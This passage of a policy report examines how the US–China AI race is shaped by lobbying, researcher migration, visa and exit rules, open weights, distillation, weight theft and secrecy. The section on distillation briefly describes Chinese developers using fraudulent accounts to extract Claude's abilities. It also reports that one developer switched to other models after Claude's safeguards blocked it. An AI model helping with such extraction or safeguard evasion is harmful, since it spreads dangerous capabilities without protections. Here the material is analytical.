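Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained that American states had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. He proposed that developers who volunteer to work with a federal body on testing their models be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. He told Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI argued that state laws would give China an advantage because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. There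 is some truth in this, but a state safety rule would not give Chinese developers the chips they lack.

OpenAI made a better case about electricity, where China is ahead. Lehane (2025) warned in October of an "electron gap", because China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. OpenAI wanted a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year, faster environmental reviews, tax credits that would cover AI data centres, and grants and loans for manufacturers. It was planning 10 gigawatts of its own data centres, so it would have been among the main beneficiaries.

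Other companies drew different conclusions from the same rival. Meta argued that restricting the export of open models would let Chinese companies set the world's standards. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, and called for more government testing of models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek became well known. JPMorganChase adds that leading firms have lobbied against export and investment restrictions, arguing that these reduce the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. Companies have thus cited China as a reason both to restrict sales to it and to allow more of them, and each company's position tends to suit its own business.

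This lobbying could speed up the race in both senses, because faster permits bring more compute sooner and fewer safety rules let companies take less care. JPMorganChase lists easier energy permits and lighter federal regulation among the American government's policies, though an administration so keen on AI might have adopted them without any lobbying. The companies have had less success in blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and in September California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

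### Do the companies mean it?

The companies reply that they are truly worried about China and sometimes give up sales because of it. The best example is Anthropic, which in September 2025 stopped serving companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That was a substantial sacrifice for a company that had earned $2.5 billion in the first nine months of the year. The ban may also have helped Anthropic commercially, since it made distillation by Chinese rivals harder and supported the company's case for export controls.

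The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a reversal in the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but by 2025 he strongly supported winning one. He may have sincerely changed his mind, because Chinese AI improved greatly in those eight years. But even if the belief is sincere, a company that thinks it must beat China has a respectable reason to build better models quickly, which its investors and customers already want.

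### What if China stopped?

American companies would probably slow down very little in the first year even if every Chinese developer verifiably stopped frontier research tomorrow. OpenAI would still need to win back customers from Anthropic and Google. Much of the spending is also hard to cancel. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, and Anthropic also has huge commitments.

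American companies might speed up if they had no new Chinese models to compete with, because they could charge more for simple tasks and spend the extra revenue on compute. The effect would grow slowly, since users could keep running the Chinese models they had already downloaded.

The best evidence that Chinese competition drives American companies comes from January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 shook the stock market. Altman responded that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Within days it launched o3-mini, its first reasoning model for free users, and charged developers 63% less for it than for the model it replaced. The timing is weak evidence, since OpenAI had said in December that it would launch o3-mini around the end of January. OpenAI's change in attitude to open models is stronger evidence. After R1, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, and in August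 2025 it released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Amazon followed with Ergo in December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI.

In these cases, Chinese competition affected what American companies sold, at what price and perhaps when. This is weaker evidence about how fast they do research. A company can launch several weeks earlier by releasing a model it has already finished, although it may shorten its safety tests to do so.

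China probably has a larger effect through politics, over several years. If China stopped competing, companies could no longer argue that a safety law would let it win, and Congress might find it easier to pass one. American developers could also agree on a slower pace more easily, because they would not have to fear that a Chinese company would overtake them. But companies also oppose regulation because of its cost, and governments want AI for economic growth, so a law would still be far from certain.

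The model by Armstrong and colleagues helps to explain why China could affect the pace only a little now but much more later. In that model, the leader's level of safety is limited to D/e, where D is the size of its lead and e, the rival's "enmity", is how much the rival minds losing. Suppose full precautions would take ten months, and the leading American company is one month ahead of another American company and six months ahead of a Chinese one. As a fraction of those ten months, its lead is 0.1 over the American rival and 0.6 over the Chinese one. If the American rival has an enmity of 0.5 and the Chinese rival an enmity of 1, the American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the Chinese rival limits it to 0.6/1 = 0.6.

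The leader has to stay within the lower of the two limits, so its safety is 0.2 whether or not China is in the race. If the American companies agreed on common precautions, that limit would disappear and the leader could raise its safety to 0.6. A Chinese halt would make a difference only after such an agreement, when it would allow the leader to take every precaution. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever the closest American competitor imposes a tighter limit than China does.

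## How does the movement of researchers change the pace?

The movement of researchers between China and the United States has so far helped the American side more. Many people working in American AI earned their first degrees in China, and most of the leading researchers who came have stayed. But fewer seem to be coming, China now trains many of its own experts, and both governments have made it harder to move between the two countries. These changes will probably narrow the American lead over several years, and could also leave the two research communities knowing less about each other.

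### What a researcher carries

When a researcher changes employers, the new employer gains their labour and their knowledge. The old employer loses the labour but keeps most of the knowledge, because former colleagues usually have it too.

Much of the useful knowledge about training a frontier model never appears in a paper. It includes how to mix the training data, how to rescue an unstable training run, and which promising ideas failed. Rediscovering those failures takes time. Suppose only one of ten methods works, and a laboratory has enough chips to test one method a month. If it tries them in random order, it will need five and a half months on average to find the right one. A new colleague who already knows the answer cuts this to the one month needed to confirm it.

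The law can forbid departing researchers to take documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from working for a competitor.

The American lead shrinks by about 18 days for each month sooner that new methods reach China, based on the formula that links compute to the lead and the same values as before. If Chinese companies learned them after three months instead of six, the lead would fall from 12 months to about 10.

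The direction in which researchers move also affects how fast the whole field advances. A researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco usually gets more chips and can test more ideas, which extends the American lead and speeds up the arrival of AGI. A researcher who moves the other way can run fewer experiments, so the move may slightly slow progress at the frontier while helping China catch up.

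### Where top researchers work

The best-known data come from MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and used the country of their first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compares the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The table also draws on *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

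| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working outside their home country | 55% | 42% |

The American share of top researchers fell, but the number in the United States probably rose. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. If the number of authors grew in proportion, the American total rose by about a third and the Chinese total almost fivefold.

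These figures are out of date, since MacroPolo has closed and its last sample is from the month after ChatGPT's release. Conference papers are also a poorer guide to frontier research than they used to be, because the leading American companies publish fewer of their methods.

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. In late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and 6 were still in training. Chance could move the 87% figure by about seven percentage points either way, but even 80% would be high after six years of worsening relations.

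Of the ten who went to China, two founded start-ups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five were professors. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot made the strongest open-weight model of late 2026, so a few returning researchers can matter a great deal.

The study follows people who were already in the United States, so it doesn't include those who never came. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of China's best graduates are staying at home. A researcher can now work on frontier models in Beijing or Hangzhou, which was much harder ten years ago.

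### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek is the best-documented example of a Chinese laboratory that relies mainly on people trained in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Johnston and Zegart used a public database of scholarly work to trace the careers of the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. About a quarter had ties to American institutions, and most of those had spent only one year in the United States.

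The Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers in June 2026, covering 356 authors of seven papers. They found affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, down from 55.2% the year before. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and ten of them have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are the most cited group.

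Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The Carnegie result seems to point the other way, but the two studies sampled different groups. Carnegie chose researchers who were in the United States and looked at how many left. Johnston and Zegart chose people who had written papers with DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so it is unsurprising that most of them live in China. The 70.3% is therefore not the share of Chinese researchers who return from America. The update also reports that a longer stay in the United States did not predict whether someone remained there, but only 13 authors had stayed five years or more.

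The count of home-trained authors is more informative, though it may be somewhat too high. A database built from publications can miss a student who went abroad and published nothing there, and almost a quarter of the authors had no known affiliation. Even so, China could evidently build a laboratory close to the frontier with staff who mostly never studied or worked at an American university. Stricter American visa rules would not have stopped most of these people.

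### Recent moves

In early 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google, where he had worked on its Gemini models, to lead basic AI research at ByteDance. Yao Shunyu also left OpenAI for a senior post at Tencent, another Chinese company. Both brought recent experience of how an American company trains its models, which published papers could not fully replace.

American companies still depend heavily on researchers from China. When Meta named the first 11 recruits to its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, seven had earned their first degrees in China. They came from other American companies, so their moves did not change the balance between the countries. Well-known researchers seem to move directly from Chinese laboratories to American ones less often, since most of the Chinese researchers in American AI arrived as students.

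Political hostility can lead Chinese researchers to leave an American company without returning to China. Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and said one reason was Anthropic's description of China as an adversary.

The most disputed departure was that of a whole company, the AI agent maker Manus, which started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026 and ordered the companies to unwind it on national security grounds, according to Prokerala's *China's new 'digital iron curtain'* (2026).

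### American visas and research money

The main American visa for skilled workers is the H-1B. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. Twenty states sued, and in June 2026 a federal judge ruled in their favour, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. An appeals court refused to revive the fee in July. In early October a California judge also struck down the policies implementing the fee because federal agencies had not followed required procedures, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

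The fee probably had little effect on the frontier laboratories while it lasted. They pay their best researchers many times that amount, and officials had exempted foreign students who were already in the country and switched to a work visa. Universities and small start-ups had more reason to worry. A separate rule that took effect in February 2026 favours AI researchers because it gave applicants with higher-paid jobs better odds in the visa lottery.

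US policy on Chinese students has changed direction quickly. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" their visas, particularly for students in critical fields. Three months later, Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The uncertainty may deter students from choosing the United States for a five-year doctorate, even if they would eventually get a visa. Sheehan and Zhuang describe similar doubts since 2018, along with prosecutions of Chinese researchers that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

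International enrolment in science and engineering at American institutions fell 9% between 2024 and 2025, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. The main cause was a 24% drop in master's students from India, so the figure is weak evidence about Chinese doctoral students in AI. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen much further, by 89% since 2017, but it doesn't define AI talent or separate Chinese arrivals from others. A fall in arrivals also takes years to shrink the workforce, because most of the people already in it stay.

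The National Science Foundation funds much of the academic computer science in the United States. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut, but the agency had already cancelled more than a thousand grants. FASEB reports that federal agencies supported about 14% of graduate students in science, engineering and health in 2024. Cuts would affect frontier companies slowly, by reducing the number of new PhDs they could hire, and some students would go straight into industry instead.

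### China's recruitment and travel limits

China tries both to attract researchers and to stop the most valuable ones from leaving. From 2008 its government recruited scientists abroad through the Thousand Talents Plan, but it stopped publicising the plan after American prosecutors began to investigate participants. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor, Qiming, offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Since October 2025 a new K visa has let young foreign science and technology graduates enter without an invitation from an employer. The visa makes no difference to Chinese citizens abroad, the group that matters most to Chinese AI, because they don't need one to return.

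Limits on AI researchers leaving China seem to have begun at DeepSeek. The Next Web reports that the company's staff started surrendering their passports in March, soon after the launch of R1. The article dates this to 2026, but R1 came out in January 2025, so the correct year is almost certainly 2025. The Wall Street Journal also reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

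In May 2026 Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before going abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not simply their rank. China has long restricted nuclear scientists and managers of state firms in this way, but extending the practice to private companies is unusual. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and the ministry responsible did not comment. The sources did not necessarily connect the limits to Manus, although the Financial Times had reported that authorities investigating the sale had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving.

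China's new exit rules took effect on 15 September. Officials can now stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology import and export rules in ways that endanger industrial or technological security. People who commit offences abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

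Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) summarises that report in *怕都跑去美國？*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, and stresses that the measure is not a blanket ban. It is unclear how many families it covers. A researcher whose family stays behind has a strong reason to come back, so the measure makes defection harder even when officials approve the researcher's trip.

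These limits could backfire. Bloomberg points out that ambitious engineers may decide to leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to restrict. They would take their talent but few secrets. The limits may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, because someone in California who takes a job in Hangzhou might not be free to leave again. China would then lose some of the people who bring home the most useful knowledge.

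### Would more departures make the race more dangerous?

A large exodus of researchers from the United States would probably delay AGI a little but make the race closer. American laboratories would lose skilled people, and Chinese ones would gain them and their knowledge of recent methods. In the theories of Armstrong and colleagues and of Harris and Vickers, a smaller lead makes both rivals work harder and take less care over safety. Both countries could therefore become less careful even as the United States slowed down.

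The researchers Carnegie followed show no sign of such an exodus. Thirteen of the 100 left in six years, or about 2% a year, and three of those did not go to China. The decline in new arrivals more plausibly threatens the American lead, but it would take effect gradually and might matter little if AGI arrived within a few years.

American restrictions could speed up that decline. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, Johnston and Zegart argue that limiting visas for Chinese students might lead China to train its own researchers faster while reducing American influence. This is plausible, but China was expanding its universities anyway, and nobody has measured how much of the growth is a response to visa policy.

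When both countries keep their researchers at home, new methods should spread more slowly. That would help preserve the American lead, and the race could become more careful if the United States used the extra time for safety. But personal contact also spreads knowledge about risks. In 2024 scientists from several countries, including China and the United States, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that they proposed shared limits, including that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers who have studied or worked together can also judge more easily whether a rival's warning about a dangerous model is sincere.

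It is hard to tell how much these ties slow the race, since scientists' proposals do not bind their governments or employers. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents in the same month that China tightened its exit rules, so official talks can continue while private travel shrinks. But officials will still need technical experts to tell them which limits are practical, and China's restrictions fall on the founders and senior researchers best placed to discuss those limits with their American counterparts.

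### Does talent still limit progress?

The movement of researchers affects the pace differently in the two countries. China has more researchers than the United States, according to Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency, yet its models are behind, mostly because it lacks chips. More researchers would help a laboratory short of chips only if they made better use of its compute. How much better depends on how far skilled people can substitute for experiments.

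How many researchers a country needs to make up for a shortage of compute depends on how much each contributes to progress. If they contribute equally, so that research speed is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers and compute, a country with an eighth of its rival's compute would need eight times as many researchers to keep up. If researchers counted twice as much as compute, it would need only 2.8 times as many. If chips strictly limited the number of useful experiments, no number of researchers would be enough.

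American laboratories have more chips than Chinese ones, but the pay they offer suggests that top researchers are still very scarce. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, but other reports that summer also described very large offers. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres can justify such a sum if one researcher's judgement prevents a few failed training runs.

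AI agents are much better at running experiments than at inventing new methods, so they replace routine research work first. Researchers who can tell which ideas are worth testing may become more valuable, because each can direct hundreds of agents. The total number of visas would then matter less to the race than where a few hundred people choose to work, and China's practice of restricting selected individuals would make more sense than a general limit on migration.

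Once AI systems could also choose the experiments, compute would matter more than where researchers move. A departing researcher would also take less of a laboratory's knowledge with them, because much of it would be in the model weights.

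## Do secrecy and information security slow the race or speed it up?

Better protection of AI models would probably slow China by a few months and give American developers more time for caution, if they chose to use it. Secrecy about what models can do and how they fail is more likely to make both countries hurry. Protection and secrecy often come together, because the simplest way to protect a laboratory is to tell outsiders nothing about it.

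Knowledge about frontier AI passes between the United States and China through publication, open-weight releases, distillation, theft and researchers who move between the two countries. Each of these channels gives whichever side is behind a different kind of help.

### Publication and open weights

A follower can learn what to build from a published method, but it still has to do the engineering and train its own model. Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI launched o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, having used perhaps a tenth of the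 compute.

If publication lets new methods reach China at once instead of after half a year, the American lead shrinks by about three and a half months in the formula that links compute to the lead. Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A company that learns of a method still needs perhaps three months to train a new model with it, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. The leader can also use published ideas. DeepSeek has published several methods for saving compute, which are available to American companies with more chips. Publication therefore narrows the gap and also brings AGI closer for everyone.

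Open weights save more work, because a developer who downloads them can skip the long first stage of training and only refine the model. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that people in the field explain China's fast progress this way. DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier, they say, and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap themselves. American open weights help China less, because they are weaker than the best Chinese ones.

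Some of this knowledge now travels from China to the United States. The American start-up Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in refining its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. By February 2026, 69% of new adaptations of open models were based on Alibaba's Qwen models, up from 1% two years earlier. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, other Chinese developers and smaller American companies would lose the most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have stronger models.

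### The distillation accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) made the dispute over distillation much more specific. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven Chinese developers and reported much larger numbers.

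| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no new count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

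The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The counts are a poor guide to how fast distillation grew, because the periods in the table differ and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Anyone who tested a Chinese model only through its developer's paid service could therefore have been testing Claude. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

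The US government endorsed the accusations on 8 September in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named six companies, adding StepFun to those Anthropic had accused and leaving out Xiaomi and SenseTime. They wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also wrote that distillation makes development significantly faster, but did not say by how much.

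The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's Commerce Ministry had already responded in the summer, when American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it said that there was no evidence for the accusations and that many American companies distil Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably because a company would have little time to copy a model that had just come out. Anthropic weakened that argument in February, when it reported that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24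 hours of its release.

After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, as KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. An analysis from Fudan University suggests that Washington has used the distillation issue to align American companies, Congress and the administration.

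Chinese developers very probably distilled American models on a large scale, though this doesn't settle whether they depend on doing so. Anthropic has a commercial interest in emphasising the threat, but it gave dates and counts for most of the companies, and the ministry's main defence is that everybody distils.

### How much time distillation saves

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Part of the evidence comes from smaller "student" models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. On a difficult mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. A student may also do well on the tests its developer had in mind but worse on everything else.

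If distillation tripled what Chinese developers got from their compute, the American advantage of 8 to 1 in the lead formula would shrink to an effective 2.7 to 1, and the lead would fall from about eight months to four. Chinese models already benefit from distillation, so by the same estimate, the lead could grow by roughly four months if American companies stopped it completely. The real figure is probably lower, because distillation does not help a company serve its users, and a developer who loses access to American models can generate some of the training data with its own models.

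Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, is more sceptical. Responding to the February accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference, but that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges, perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments) in total, could meaningfully improve a model's refinement. Lambert still did not consider distillation a crucial factor, and thought its effect on the gap would be hard to measure in months. The best models now learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and improves from its own successes and failures, and another model's answers cannot replace those attempts.

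The September counts are about ten times larger than those Lambert assessed, which weakens the part of the argument that depends on quantity, but the point about reinforcement learning still holds. SCSP, which is more alarmed, also concedes that test scores cannot show how much of China's gains came from its own engineering and how much from distillation.

The White House claimed in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models match the originals only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example. If Lebovic is right, the White House underestimated how useful distillation is to a follower that also does good work of its own.

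Distillation can make the race less careful as well as closer. Anthropic found in its own research that a student model can acquire dangerous biological or cyber skills from exchanges that hardly mention those subjects, without acquiring the original model's safeguards. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu tried to learn cyber skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One developer's precautions do less good if a competitor sells a similar model with weaker ones.

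### Stolen methods and stolen weights

The best-known theft case concerns methods. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 confidential pages in 2022 and 2023 while founding an AI company in China. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

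In August the judge overturned part of Ding's conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade-secret counts but acquitted Ding of espionage, finding the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and the evidence of collusion with the Chinese government insufficient, as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. Ding is appealing the trade-secret convictions. The State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

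The case proves that one employee could take a great deal from a leading company. It is poor evidence that China runs an organised campaign to steal AI secrets, or that the theft saved Chinese developers any time. Chip designs are of limited use to a country that cannot make the chips. Software for connecting thousands of chips would be more useful, since Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them.

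Stealing a model's weights would save China more time than stealing anything else, because it would get a finished model. Suppose China is eight months behind and copies the best American model today. The gap closes at once, but then grows by a day each day, because the American developer keeps improving its models while China has only the copy. After eight months the gap is back to its original size, and China could have trained an equally good model itself. A single theft therefore helps only temporarily, unless the stolen model speeds up China's own research or China can steal again. China would also need enough chips to run the model, and with an eighth of America's compute it could run far fewer copies.

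### How well companies guard their weights

In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels that companies and governments still use. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
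| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* places today's frontier companies at roughly level 3, which would not keep out a determined state. It also describes a reported incident in April 2026 in which a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the company announced it. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but Anthropic had restricted this model because of its cyber abilities.

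Companies do not promise more than this. Anthropic says it meets its own standard, ASL-3. It once committed to protecting its future models against states, but in February 2026 it moved level 4 to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that it would fall behind if it took on such costs alone. Williams and Freund report this change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, along with a claim by Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, that level 5 is not yet possible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still separates its industry-wide recommendations from its own plans.

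Other developers make similarly limited claims. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all rely on security to keep extremists from using their models to make biological weapons. The companies' argument covers extremists but not states, and the writer doubts that their security is good enough to stop even extremists.

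Competition helps explain the gap. Strong security costs money, and it slows researchers by limiting who can access the weights and which tools they can use. Other American companies share the benefits, since they also gain when China stays behind, so each company has a reason to spend less on security than would be best for all of them. RAND has outlined several remedies, including government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, a programme that authorises developers for federal use, and an industry body that certifies its members. A rule that applied to every American company would remove Anthropic's objection that it cannot act alone.

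### Both countries are closing up

American developers restricted access to their models in 2026. Anthropic now asks suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail. Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the output less useful for training other models. Keeping a model private is the simplest and most effective measure. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. But a company that keeps a model private gives up the revenue from selling access to it, and Lambert expects no leading laboratory to stop selling access soon.

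In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI ask companies to go further by sharing information about users they suspect of distillation and altering the answers they give those users, so that the copied data is less useful. Anthropic noted in May that a House committee had voted unanimously for a bill against distillation.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover running a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies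 must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Under the exemption, the proposal would not withdraw any model that people can already download. It could still affect future models, because officials could refuse or delay even a simplified licence. Beijing could then stop open-weight releases without announcing a general ban. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

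*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that limits on exporting cryptography failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and Washington had largely abandoned them by 2000. The comparison fits published AI methods and open weights well, but it fits closed models less well because a rival can't download their weights. The paper adds that the mere possibility of losing access to satellites led both allies and rivals to build their own. China already builds its own AI models, so American limits on access can add only a little to its motive to do so.

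### Why a leader wants better security

A lead gives a developer time for caution only if the follower cannot copy its work. Suppose an American company spends three months testing a finished model before release. If a Chinese competitor steals the weights after one month, it can use the model for two months while the American company is still testing, and it may skip the tests. A company that expects this has much less reason to wait. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a theft that cut the lead to zero would leave no room for precautions.

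Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the gaps in chip controls. It expects that in a close race, companies would release models without careful testing and governments would avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind.

The lead formula gives a rough estimate of the delay required. At the present compute ratio, a 12-month lead requires new methods to take about half a year to reach China. A 24-month lead requires a delay of almost 26 months, much longer than the few months DeepSeek took to follow o1. The compute gap may widen, which would make a long lead easier to get, but security alone seems unlikely to produce a 24-month lead.

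Even a secure lead over China doesn't guarantee caution, because the leading company would still face American competitors, who can hire its staff.

### What secrecy costs

Security measures that protect a country's lead can also hide that lead from its rival. Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about a rival's abilities is the main danger before AGI. If she is right, secrecy adds to the danger, because officials who cannot see a rival's progress may plan for the worst case.

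Two other chapters of the volume by Kreps and colleagues show why the problem is hard to escape. Karl Mueller's list of ways to discourage an attack on a country's AGI project includes concealing and hardening its facilities, so that an attack looks likely to fail, and reassuring the rival through transparency. But a government that hides its data centres gives up much of its ability to reassure. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspection is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart, so a more effective inspection would also be a greater threat to that country's security.

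Secrecy also makes safety research less useful. In Gan's model, a year of ordinary safety work leaves about 36% of the later danger. If American and Chinese researchers each did that much work and made entirely different discoveries, sharing them would cut the danger to 0.36 × 0.36, or about 13%. Keeping them secret would leave both countries at 36%. Real discoveries would overlap, so sharing would help less than this, but it would still help both countries.

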